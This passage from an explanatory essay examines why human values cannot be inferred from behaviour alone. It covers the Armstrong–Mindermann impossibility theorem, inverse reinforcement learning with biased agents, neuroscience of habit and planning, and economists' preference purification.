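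However, physicists want to know what would have happened under other conditions as well as what will happen. A degenerate theory can give absurd answers about those other conditions. If its only law is a list of what happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so publishing a country's nuclear launch codes would have had no effect on history.

But we can usually test such claims by creating the conditions and seeing what happens. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the man would do in every situation, and therefore the result of every such test, but still does not know what he wants. The comparison with physics therefore does not weaken their first theorem.

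It does not weaken the argument about reversed signs either. In physics, we could swap the labels of positive and negative electric charge, adjust the equations to match, and predict the same experimental results. Such reversals are harmless because nobody is trying to maximise positive charge. A helper is trying to maximise the man's reward, so the sign of that reward matters.

The conjecture is harder to defend. Any program for the sensible pair also determines the man's biases, so it must be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both his policy and his biases. But we don't know whether that program is much longer than the shortest one for his policy alone. A few more instructions could extract the biases if the program for his policy already contains a sensible planner and reward function; otherwise, describing them could take much more code. Nobody has found a simple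 way to extract the biases, which is some evidence for the conjecture, but not strong evidence, because nobody has found the shortest program for a person's policy either.

The research on separate control systems gives a better reason to doubt that the shortest program would separate what the man values from how he decides. The program might include a model of the world, stored values, links between situations and actions that operate regardless of results, and built-in responses to cues. It could predict perfectly that he will take chocolate downstairs and water upstairs without identifying the utilities used in planning as what he wants and the rest as how he decides.

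With such a program, a short instruction might be enough to add this division, so the sensible pair might be only slightly more complex than the degenerate ones. The instruction would still have to come from something other than his behaviour, such as evidence about how his brain works or a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake. A similarly short instruction could identify the habits as his values instead, and a helper who followed it would bring him more chocolate.

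## What could supply the information that behaviour leaves out?

The impossibility theorem applies to an observer who knows everything a person would do but nothing about how the person's mind produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show what such an observer may miss.

### One call, two motives

Alice and Bob are playing Texas Hold'em. The shared cards include two tens and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, which means giving up the hand, but she calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands.

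She may want the money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. She must expect to win if she wants money, and to lose if she wants Bob. Either expectation is reasonable. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, and only one of them beats her, so based on the cards alone, her chance of winning is 99.9%. If she goes by Bob's confidence, she might put it at 20%.

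Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that Alice could be following. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. With the numbers above, both programs call, but anyone who read the code would conclude that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

That conclusion depends on the labels in the code. Both programs contain a number labelled as Alice's chance of winning. If the number in the second program is really Bob's chance of winning, the program calls when Bob will probably lose, so this Alice is trying to win money too. A programmer can tell us what a label means, but the neurons in Alice's brain have no labels.

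We could also watch Alice for longer. *Figuring out what Alice wants* accepts that her motive would soon become clear from how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But the theorem allows for an Alice who wants Bob and acts in every situation exactly as a money-seeker would. Her behaviour cannot rule this out, so we dismiss it because it does not fit our idea of a human being.

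### Black boxes and labelled boxes

Someone with black-box knowledge of an agent can predict what it will do in any situation. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge adds reliable labels for the parts of the algorithm, such as beliefs, preferences and the procedure that selects an action. If we had a poker player's algorithm as code, but with the variable names replaced by random strings, we would have white-box knowledge of the player but not structured white-box knowledge.

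Even complete knowledge of behaviour leaves many possible algorithms, though simplicity is often a good guide to which one is at work. Complete knowledge of the algorithm would still not settle which parts to label "beliefs" and which to label "preferences", and simplicity helps much less here. We could swap the two labels between parts with similar connections. We could also apply both labels to wires that only pass information along and call everything else the action selector, which gives us the planner that ignores its reward function. There may also be no part of the brain to label "preferences". An onlooker might calculate a person's preferences from many parts of the brain, using a formula that the brain does not contain.

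We can narrow the choice by adding assumptions about what the labels mean. For instance, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a part that changes with every new observation probably holds beliefs. This is a normative assumption, because observing behaviour cannot establish it. It can also mislead us, as with the man at the vending machines, who stopped wanting chocolate in the time it took to eat a box of it, while his belief that machine A gives chocolate may not have changed for years.

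### What brain science could settle about the man's choices

Suppose neuroscientists could trace each of the man's choices to its source. Upstairs, at the unfamiliar machine, they find that his brain searches a model of the world, gives water a score of 4 and chocolate a score of 1, and picks the option with the higher score. Downstairs, they find a link between seeing machine A and pressing its button, and this link does not use the scores.

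This would count heavily against the explanation that he prefers chocolate and takes water upstairs because unfamiliar machines confuse him, since his planning upstairs works properly and favours water. The neuroscientists could also test the idea that he would act the same way whatever he wanted. If they lowered the score for water from 4 to 0, he would switch to chocolate upstairs, so the idea is wrong there. He would keep pressing A downstairs, so the idea is right there, at least for the wants that his planning uses.

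The measurements would not show that a high score for an option means he wants it. Someone could say that the scores measure how bad each option is, and that he reliably picks the worst. That description uses different words for the same mechanism, so no further measurement could refute it. To reject it, we have to add an assumption that does not come from the brain scan, something like "people who think carefully usually try to get what they want". Almost everyone would accept that assumption.

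We would also have to decide what to call the link downstairs. It might be a stored value left over from when he was hungry, or a value-free product of repetition, as in Collins's model. We could use evidence about the brain to find out which. Either way, calling it a mistake assumes that the scores used in planning are the ones that count.

Neuroscientists are a long way from measurements like these. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* predicts that most neuroscientists and cognitive scientists would not expect to be able to extract people's mental models, and the judgements attached to them, within ten years.

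### Do the best predictive models contain a reward?

Labelling would be easier if every good model of human choice had one part that clearly served as a reward function. Researchers can now check many different models for such a part because they no longer have to write each one by hand. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite short computer programs over many generations. They first kept the programs that best predicted the choices of people or animals, then looked for simpler ones that predicted them nearly as well.

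They applied this method to five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and fruit flies. The most accurate programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks did. Of the 58 programs, including the simplified ones, 54 were significantly more accurate than the best models researchers had designed for the same tasks.

The human participants chose repeatedly between four keys that each gave between 1 and 100 points. In the programs, the latest reward from a key replaces that key's old value, while the values of the other keys drift towards the recent average reward. Suppose a key gave 90 points a few turns ago and has just given 60. Its value is now 60, and the earlier 90 affects only the values of the other keys, which it raised. A key's latest reward should therefore encourage people to choose it again, while its earlier rewards should encourage them to switch. In a standard model-free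 learner, the earlier rewards would also encourage choosing the key again. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found the pattern that the programs predicted.

None of this shows what the participants wanted. The program takes the points as an input, so it does not have to infer what a point is worth to anyone or why. It contains a memory of the last payout, some drifting estimates, and a separate tendency to repeat recent choices.

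The monkeys chose between three images, and occasionally a new image replaced one of them. Earlier models treated a monkey's attraction to a new image as a bonus added to the reward it expected. Eight of the nine programs did better by tracking novelty separately from expected reward, which let the attraction fade at its own rate. Monkeys may like new images for their own sake, or evolution may have given them a taste for novelty because it helps them find rewards. The programs fit both accounts, so someone who wanted to help a monkey would still have to decide whether to give it new images or just show it which image brings the most reward.

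The labels in the programs can also mislead. The language model gave the parts familiar names such as "learning rate" and "q-values" (a standard term for stored action values), and the human programs at first appeared to update the chosen key's value gradually. Kasenberg and colleagues had to remove parts of the programs, to see which ones mattered, before they discovered that the programs overwrote the old value. They describe the programs as candidate hypotheses, with no guarantee that the brain works the same way.

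Research on gambling gives more support to a separate reward. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes a study by Peterson and colleagues that used more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. Given all the data, an unconstrained neural network predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory, but a mixture of the classic theories did equally well and needed far less data. These theories contain a utility function, which gives a number to each sum of money, and some also distort the probabilities. A very accurate model can therefore contain a part that resembles a reward, at least when people compare stated sums and odds.

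Even then, we have to interpret the other parts. A person who gives too much weight to a small chance of winning may be making a mistake or may enjoy hoping for an unlikely prize, and the formula is the same in both cases.

One critic of the argument from simplicity expects this difficulty to remain however much the science improves. Even with the simplest model of a person, the critic argues, we will have to debate which components an AI system should be faithful to, which we would call the reward, and which it should try to improve upon, which we would call the planner. The critic suspects that these debates may be impossible to settle because they are partly philosophical.

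### How people read one another

People often agree about what someone wants and when someone has made a mistake. Most of us can tell when someone is angry, and we accept that being drunk impairs judgement. The impossibility theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation.

*Figuring out what Alice wants* proposes to extract these assumptions from people and build them into the machine. The essay calls learning human values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". It points out that the same assumptions could be used to interpret anyone, whereas one person's values do not reveal another's.

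A commenter objects that the assumptions are just as hard to identify as the values. Suppose Ruth watches the poker game and reports that Alice wants money. To learn from Ruth's report how people interpret each other, we have to assume that Ruth is honest and not mistaken, which is the kind of assumption we hoped to extract.

The essay's author concedes that extracting the assumptions is no easier, but thinks it is possible if we look inside the brain. People imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others, and he proposes to treat these labels as the raw material of preferences. This relies on the normative assumption that the labels correspond to what people really prefer. We must also know whose labels they are, because if Alice is imagining what Bob is thinking, her brain may represent his wish to win as well as her own wishes.

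### Preference as a stance

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* goes further and claims that a person's preferences are an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, rather than a fact about the world. It compares this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. We take the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. This works well for a computer program that plays Go, even if we know nothing about its code.

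We can test the intentional stance by checking its predictions. The preference stance uses similar reasoning, but its purpose is to find out what people want so that we can help them get it. Accurate predictions cannot show that we have correctly identified what a person wants, because different accounts of their wants can lead to the same predictions.

The essay suggests that the preference stance feels like simple observation because evolution has given us the machinery for empathy. People once used the same machinery to explain the weather. "Thor is angry" sounds simpler than the theory of electromagnetism, but only to someone whose brain can already model anger. A superintelligent AI without this machinery might predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and according to the essay it "would not be wrong."

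A commenter called Veedrac disagrees, using an analogy with temperature. We could design a thermometer that gives lower numbers to hotter things, and nothing about heat requires the usual scale, but some things would still be hotter than others. Similarly, many reward functions might describe Veedrac equally well, but he says it is a plain fact that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony.

The analogy shows that a choice of numbers can be arbitrary even when the thing they measure is not. But a hot stove melts ice whichever temperature scale we use, and the theorem rules out using behaviour as a similar independent check on preferences. Veedrac proposes using feelings instead, because he thinks we can know that some mental states are good and others bad. If he is right, the explanation with both signs reversed is false, not just unhelpful. In practice, though, an observer would need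 to know which brain states go with which feelings in someone else. The observer would also need to assume that people want what feels good, but people with addictions can want a drug that they expect to disappoint them.

### Inferring values from other values

An observer who accepts enough assumptions to identify some of a person's values may be able to work out others. Bayesian theory of mind is a family of models that do this for actions, by calculating which beliefs and wants would best explain what a person did, given what the observer already knew. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes to extend these models so that they also infer values from other values. His formula is roughly:

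value of an outcome = its own reward + the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes

Suppose Miriam would value having flu at −100. She believes her risk of catching it is 15% without a vaccination and 5% with one. Vaccination then improves her expected value from −15 to −5, which makes it worth 10. If the injection is unpleasant, with a reward of −2, being vaccinated is worth 8 overall. If she believed she was already immune, vaccination would not change her risk, and its value would fall to −2.

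An IRL algorithm given data on Miriam getting vaccinated might infer that she values vaccination for its own sake, and so fail to predict that she would also avoid a colleague with flu. The proposed method could predict this and even infer values that a person has never had a chance to express. For example, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom.

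The method assumes that people value means in proportion to how well they think those means serve their ends, but the evidence about learning suggests that they often don't. For example, rats will work for a cue that used to come before sugar solution even after the solution has become unpleasant. To use the method, we also need to know what people believe. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If we already know that he hates anchovies, a mistake is more likely, but we can't learn that he hates them from this choice alone.

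Knowing what people believe raises the question of how to help them when their beliefs are false. If someone values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it is harmless, a helper has to choose between what the smoker wants now and what he would want if he knew the truth. De Font-Reaulx leaves this question open.

### A few labelled examples

A small number of human judgements might be enough for a machine to begin learning human preferences. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which we label a few cases, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational", and the machine generalises from them. It can then learn from psychology papers, novels and everything else that people have written about each other. Without the labels, it could predict what people write but would have no basis for treating any of it as true, so it could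 not use a paper about a bias as evidence about that bias.

In Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much someone will pay for chocolate, and so can its taste. We call the first effect a bias and the second a preference, but Armstrong argues that they are formally very similar. A machine that learned this distinction from a few examples might sort similar cases correctly but get unfamiliar ones wrong. Making it more intelligent would not help, just as an ideal learner could not learn to classify images correctly from wrong labels.

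A commenter on the essay suggests using what people approve of as a second source of information. For example, people seem to discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences. If Ruth approves of going straight to the pharmacy but stops at the bakery, a machine could attribute the difference to bias. This assumes that her preferences are the same in both cases and only her biases differ. A bias that affected her approval and her actions equally would remain hidden, and she might approve of the pharmacy partly because it sounds responsible. The commenter expects the method would still need some labels, but perhaps fewer.

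### Learning the reward and the biases together

Some researchers have tried to infer people's rewards and their biases at the same time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this by listing the possible departures from rationality in advance. Its model allows for false beliefs, random noise and hyperbolic discounting, and distinguishes people who foresee their own temptations from those who do not.

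In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop was closer to the starting point, so the route makes no sense for a well-informed person who wanted a doughnut all along, or for someone who simply preferred the café. A noisy-rational model can explain the route only as a random error. The model that Evans and colleagues propose can also infer that the person preferred the café, failed to foresee the temptation, and gave in.

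They then gave the model three trips by one person, two ending in doughnuts and one at the café. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, while a model that didn't allow for temptation gave doughnuts the higher probability. To check the answer, Evans and colleagues asked 50 people, and 54% judged that the person preferred the café. The model roughly matched human judgement, but the judges were almost evenly split and nobody knew the right answer. Evans and colleagues recognise that the field needs a better standard than people's guesses about each other.

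The model also cannot identify a bias that is not on its list. Given data on the man at the vending machines, it would have to attribute his habit to noise, a false belief, temptation or a liking for chocolate.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list by training a neural network to imitate how the person plans, including any biases. They tested this on simulated people moving around grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Some were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half also had random noise in their choices.

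Shah and colleagues needed two assumptions to get around the impossibility theorem. The first was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still allows for someone who pursues the opposite of what she wants, so they added one of two further assumptions. One was that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks, and can learn how she plans from those before inferring her rewards in the others. The alternative was that the person is close to optimal. In that case, they first trained a neural network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

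To measure success, they calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

| How the observer treated the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people are optimal | 67% |
| Assumed that people are noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started from an optimal planner and adjusted it | 86% |
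| Learned it together with the rewards, with no starting point | 3% |

Both versions of the second assumption helped. Without either of them, the method learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, yet it was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the method that started from an optimal planner. An observer who chose between these methods by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have picked the one that failed to learn what the person wanted.

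The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For an optimal person, an exact planning algorithm recovered rewards worth 98% of the maximum, while the two learning methods achieved about 87%. For biased people without noise, the exact algorithm achieved between 88% and 99%, even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. Knowing which square was best was enough to score well, and most of these people eventually reached it. But when people were noisily rational, the same algorithm achieved only 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers need a compromise between learning biases from data and using what psychologists already know about them.

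Later work has continued both approaches. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on psychological theory and accounts for the limits of people's attention. *Supervised Reward Inference* relies on data and, like the first method of Shah and colleagues, needs examples with known rewards, which are hard to get for real people.

The assumption that a person plans the same way in similar environments is also doubtful for anyone with habits. The man's two vending machines may look alike and sell the same things, but he plans at the one upstairs and buys chocolate out of habit at the familiar one downstairs. Suppose an algorithm is given the information that he wants water upstairs, and correctly learns from his choices there that he takes what he wants. If it applies the same planner downstairs, it will infer that he wants chocolate. To avoid this mistake,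 it would also need examples of his choices at familiar machines, along with the information that he wanted water there too.

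## Which system's values, if any, are the person's own?

The man at the vending machines takes water when he plans and chocolate out of habit. Most of us would conclude that he wants water, but that conclusion assumes that planning is a better guide to his values than habit is.

Luke Muehlhauser argued tentatively for this assumption in his 2012 essay *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*. At the time, he ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety nonprofit whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had proposed that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. To apply this proposal, which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition, we need to know what people already want, but their choices are too inconsistent to maximise any one utility function. Muehlhauser suggested that people might still have a utility function in the goal-directed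 system, hidden by habits and Pavlovian responses.

He relied on a 2011 chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, which makes the more modest claim that the three systems can make different choices even if they share a single utility function. Planning comes closest to following that function, while a model-free learner may use out-of-date values and Pavlovian responses can be disastrous in unusual situations. Ignoring habits and Pavlovian responses loses none of the person's values if the systems share a utility function, but might discard something the person cares about if they don't.

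The hypothesis therefore needs more support than Dayan's chapter provides. Planning has to be coherent and have its own goals, and people have to be willing, on reflection, to disown what the other two systems make them do. Muehlhauser acknowledged that nobody knew whether planning used anything like a coherent utility function, and he later changed his claim that he "would" embrace its preferences to say only that he "might".

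### Is planning coherent?

People can be inconsistent even when they have plenty of time to think. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a version of the Allais paradox with two choices, one between gambles 1 and 2 and the other between gambles 3 and 4.

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
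| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $500,000 has a utility of a, and winning $2,500,000 has a utility of b. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers gamble 1 only if a is greater than 0.1b + 0.89a, or 0.11a is greater than 0.1b. She prefers gamble 4 only if 0.1b is greater than 0.11a, so no values of a and b are consistent with both preferences.

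Leonard Savage, who developed the axioms that these choices violate, initially made the same choices. He then imagined settling each gamble by drawing one of 100 lottery tickets. For 89 of the tickets, the two gambles in each pair pay the same prize, so only the other 11 matter, and those 11 present the same choice in both pairs. This reassured him that his axioms were right, although he still felt drawn to his original choices.

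Reflection can therefore make someone's preferences more coherent, but this doesn't show that they had a coherent utility function all along. Savage had to change one of his preferences to satisfy the axioms, but changing either one would have worked. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the attraction of a guaranteed $500,000 is a Pavlovian response that interferes with planning. That may be true, but if we attribute every inconsistency to another system, planning becomes coherent by definition.

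Plans also vary with the planner's current state. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. It is coherent to want more food when hungry, but these workers would be equally hungry at delivery whichever time they chose. Likewise, the man who has just finished his chocolates might order water for next Tuesday, then prefer chocolate when Tuesday comes.

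We may not be able to isolate the goal-directed system. Dolan and Dayan describe goal-directed and habitual control as probably two ends of a spectrum. A commenter on the essay points out that a plan can include a step that the person doesn't understand but that worked last time. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain calculates values at all for many choices, since people could learn directly what to do in each situation.

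### Where planning gets its goals

A planner can work out that machine B gives water, but it cannot infer from this that water is worth having. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's essay asks where the planner's final goals come from. Incentive learning is part of the answer. When an animal eats a food, its body's reactions supply some of the utilities that planning uses.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why evolution made people care about food for its own sake, when it could have made them care only about having offspring. They answer that the relevant information comes from two sources. Evolutionary history has established that food is good for us, while the individual knows where food is today. If people simply want food, their choices can use both kinds of information. On this account, evolution provided the planner's basic goals just as it provided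 Pavlovian responses.

This does not make the goals any less the person's own. Ruth's wish to be healthy is hers even if evolution gave it to her. But it does weaken the case for treating planning as the source of her values, because planning may only be a good way to pursue values that come from elsewhere.

Yudkowsky was suspicious of the hypothesis because it was so convenient. His own proposal would be much easier to carry out if it kept only the part of the mind with a coherent utility function. But he imagined someone pointing out afterwards that love and friendship had been in the other two systems.

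One commenter suggests that natural selection may not have made any one system's values right in isolation, because it acts on what people do, which depends on all the systems together. Suppose seeing a friend is worth 20 to someone, but an automatic attraction to familiar company has always supplied 15 of this, so the planning system needs to supply only the other 5. If we used the planning system's values alone, an evening of overtime worth 10 would beat an evening with the friend.

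Another commenter replies that planning should be able to predict the effects of the other systems. But she can predict that she will feel drawn to her friend without counting that attraction as a reason to go. If we do count it, we accept that some of her values come from outside planning.

### Would people disown their habits and impulses?

Ruth readily disowns her wrong turn at the corner, but other automatic responses are harder to give up. One commenter on the essay describes his thinking as borderline sociopathic in many situations, but says his empathy and ethical inhibitions give him strong emotions even about abstract ethical problems and have kept him from doing anything ugly. He wonders whether these responses come entirely from the habitual and Pavlovian systems. Another says the part of his brain that does arithmetic would happily kill a million people to save a million and ten,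 but something that feels like an aversion stops him. A person might well want to keep that aversion after thinking about it carefully.

People can also approve of a habit while regretting some of its results. Suppose the man visits machine A 100 times. On 95 visits he is hungry and chocolate is the right choice. On the other 5 he is full and loses 3 by not taking water, so his habit loses him 15 in total. If stopping to think reduced his reward by 0.5 each time, planning on every visit would lose him 50. He could reasonably endorse the habit and still be grateful to anyone who handed him water on those five visits.

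Asking people what they endorse on reflection may also favour planning from the start, because reflection is deliberate thought. Reflection still has some worth, since we have no obvious alternative way to examine our values. But if people endorse planning when they reflect, that is only weak evidence that the Pavlovian and habitual systems contain nothing of value.

A more radical objection is that people would, on reflection, reject most of what all three systems produce. Vladimir Nesov's version would be that a part of the brain and a goal are different kinds of thing, so no part of the brain is a person's true goals.

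In the discussion, Muehlhauser agreed that he would reject most of the preferences that planning produces too, because he proposed to embrace only an improved version of them. He also accepted that extracting preferences from the brain first and improving them afterwards might not work.

### Wanting something and enjoying it

Neuroscientists distinguish "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward or its cue, from "liking", the pleasure of receiving it. The two usually go together. Dayan and Berridge report that in the salt experiment, the rats that approached the salt lever sometimes also licked their lips or paws, as they would for a pleasant taste. But wanting and liking can separate, as in some people with addictions.

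A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay worries that a world built to satisfy our plans might not be much fun, because much of our enjoyment may come from things we do instinctively. Muehlhauser replied that, on reflection, we would want to redesign our minds so that getting what we want gives us pleasure. Another commenter asked why we shouldn't instead learn to want what already gives us pleasure.

The same commenter imagines Kelly, who craves a pickle milkshake that she would find disgusting. A helper could tell her so, remove the craving, alter her sense of taste, find her a similar drink, or let her try the milkshake and learn. Which of these would help depends partly on which system produces the craving. If Kelly is planning to get the milkshake because she expects it to be delicious, telling her the truth should be enough. If a picture of the milkshake triggers a Pavlovian response, she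 might believe the helper and still crave the drink.

We can't solve the problem by counting only enjoyment. Ruth wants her medicine even though she doesn't enjoy taking it. People's reports of their own happiness are also inconsistent. Infante and colleagues point out that when people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, the weight they give each part of life depends on what they happen to be thinking about.

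### Purified preferences in economics

Economists have the same problem when they try to measure welfare from inconsistent choices. Peysakhovich assumes that the deliberate system's reward is the dieter's true welfare. One argument for this assumption is that people sometimes pay to restrict their own impulses, for example by hiring a personal trainer to get them out of bed at six. But they make these arrangements in advance, when the deliberate system has the most influence, so the payment reflects that system's values without showing that they should override the other system's.

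Peysakhovich also suggests that the automatic system learns from experience that doughnuts are delicious, but never learns about the later harm of breaking a diet. This is a good reason to trust the deliberate system if its reward already includes the pleasure of the taste. If it doesn't, his measure of welfare leaves out a real pleasure. If we add the automatic system's reward to that measure with a weight of w, the doughnut is worth w − 1 and the kale is worth 1, so kale is better for the dieter if w is less than 2. We can infer from the dieter's behaviour how strongly each system influences her choices, but not how much each should count towards her welfare.

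Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid judging between systems. According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel's method separates the objects a person chooses between from "ancillary conditions", which affect the choice but which the analyst considers irrelevant to welfare. If someone prefers one object to another under all conditions, the analyst accepts that preference. If the preference changes with the conditions, the analyst removes any choices the person made while unable to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision, and checks whether the remaining choices agree.

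For the man at the vending machines, the objects are chocolate and water, and the floor he is on is an ancillary condition. His choices conflict, so at first the method gives no ranking. If we find that he wasn't paying attention downstairs, we can remove the choice he made there and conclude that water is better for him, but only if we treat inattention as an impairment. Someone who admired spontaneity might instead remove the choice he made upstairs, arguing that he was overthinking it.

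Some conflicts remain even when nobody seems impaired. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would typically sell it for no less than $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. If one person had both valuations, Bernheim and Rangel's method would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but could not rank it against $5, because the person would refuse to sell the mug for $5 but would choose $5 over a mug.

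Other economists specify the mistakes in advance and calculate what the person would choose without them. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They fit a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then remove both effects and use what is left to choose the treatment. This is much like IRL with an assumed planner and has the same weakness. If the patient really cares more about losing health than gaining it, the method removes one of his values along with his mistakes.

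### A rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues call this approach preference purification, and argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell distorts the person's choices through poor information and weak self-control, but the agent inside always knows what it wants. Economists who use the approach explain these distortions in detail, but offer no psychological explanation of how the agent inside forms coherent preferences.

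The inner agent might be system 2. Infante and colleagues reply that the automatic processes of system 1 evolved before system 2's deliberate thinking, so they should produce reasonably successful behaviour without it. Deliberate thinking may mainly help when system 1 has difficulty, so we have no reason to assume that system 2 could make every decision on its own.

Their main argument uses an imaginary person called SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as an ordinary man called Joe but unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. If Joe is making a mistake by letting position decide, SuperReasoner should choose the same food wherever it is. He knows exactly how much fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better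 overall. If they don't, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without any error of reasoning.

If we insist that a rational person must always have a preference, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, perhaps arbitrarily, and we would have no way of knowing which. It would be hard to argue that Joe had this preference all along.

The argument works best when a person's reasons don't settle the answer. Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to call some choices mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. The man's chocolate seems closer to the electricity case, because he clearly ranks water above chocolate whenever he thinks about it. Ruth's pastry is more like the cake, because she has to weigh immediate pleasure against a resolution. There may be no fact about how much each should count.

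*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences only have to be structurally rational, they can serve as a standard for judging her choices even if no rational agent inside her formed them. This answers the psychological objection, but it doesn't tell us which coherent preferences to use. A person could consistently value the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues use to develop their criticism, also objected to that criticism. In *‘On the Econ within’*, they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

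*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. Its axioms include consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that people's own choices determine what is good for them, and normative context-independence, the principle that what is good for them does not depend on irrelevant circumstances. If the man's choices depend on which floor he is on, we have to give up one of these axioms. Consumer sovereignty implies that chocolate is better for him downstairs and water upstairs, but to keep context-independence we have to overrule his choice on one floor.

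Sugden himself would stop looking for hidden preferences. According to Jason Collins's *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with contractarianism, which asks what arrangements people could agree to. On this view, we might keep both machines stocked and let the man press whichever button he likes. That seems sensible for a building manager, but it gives little guidance to a friend who can bring the man only one item.

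### Turning habits into goals

People may also use their habits and impulses to form new goals. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that this is the function of rationalisation, in which a person acts, makes up beliefs and desires that would have justified the action, and then adopts them. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between holidays in Greece and Thailand. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more.

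Cushman argues that rationalisation can help because actions produced by instincts, habits and social norms often contain useful information. He agrees that it would be harmful if every action came from either good reasoning or a mistake. Someone who wants biscuits from the kitchen but walks into the living room by mistake gains nothing by deciding that she never wanted biscuits.

Cushman gives the example of an infant who crawls to a high edge and pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous or wanting to avoid a fall. If she then concludes that heights are dangerous, she has explained her behaviour wrongly, but the belief is true and useful. Cushman compares this inference to inverse planning, the kind of calculation that IRL performs. An algorithm that fitted a reward function to the infant's behaviour would make the same error and could learn the same useful lesson.

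If Cushman is right, we can't cleanly separate the planner's values from those of the other systems, because an earlier impulse may have become one of the planner's goals. Rationalisation also wouldn't reveal a hidden utility function, since it creates desires that did not exist when the person acted. Suppose the man notices that he always presses A and concludes that he must love chocolate. This conclusion is a good guide on most days, when he is hungry and chocolate is worth 10 to him, but a poor one after he has eaten a whole box.

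*Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that Cushman goes too far in claiming that rationalisation is mostly right on average, and that it is unlikely to help in many important areas of life. Other critics say that he has not identified any habits that people would benefit from rationalising. The holiday experiment shows how rationalisation can fail, because its participants had made no real choice to learn from.

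Another difficulty is that Cushman measures usefulness by evolutionary fitness, which he takes to be the shared purpose of reasoning, instinct and habit. What is good for fitness can be bad for the person. If Ruth explained eating her pastry by deciding that her health doesn't matter much to her, she would have made her beliefs and actions consistent, but she would have given up something she had good reason to want.

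### Values in the way people divide up possibilities

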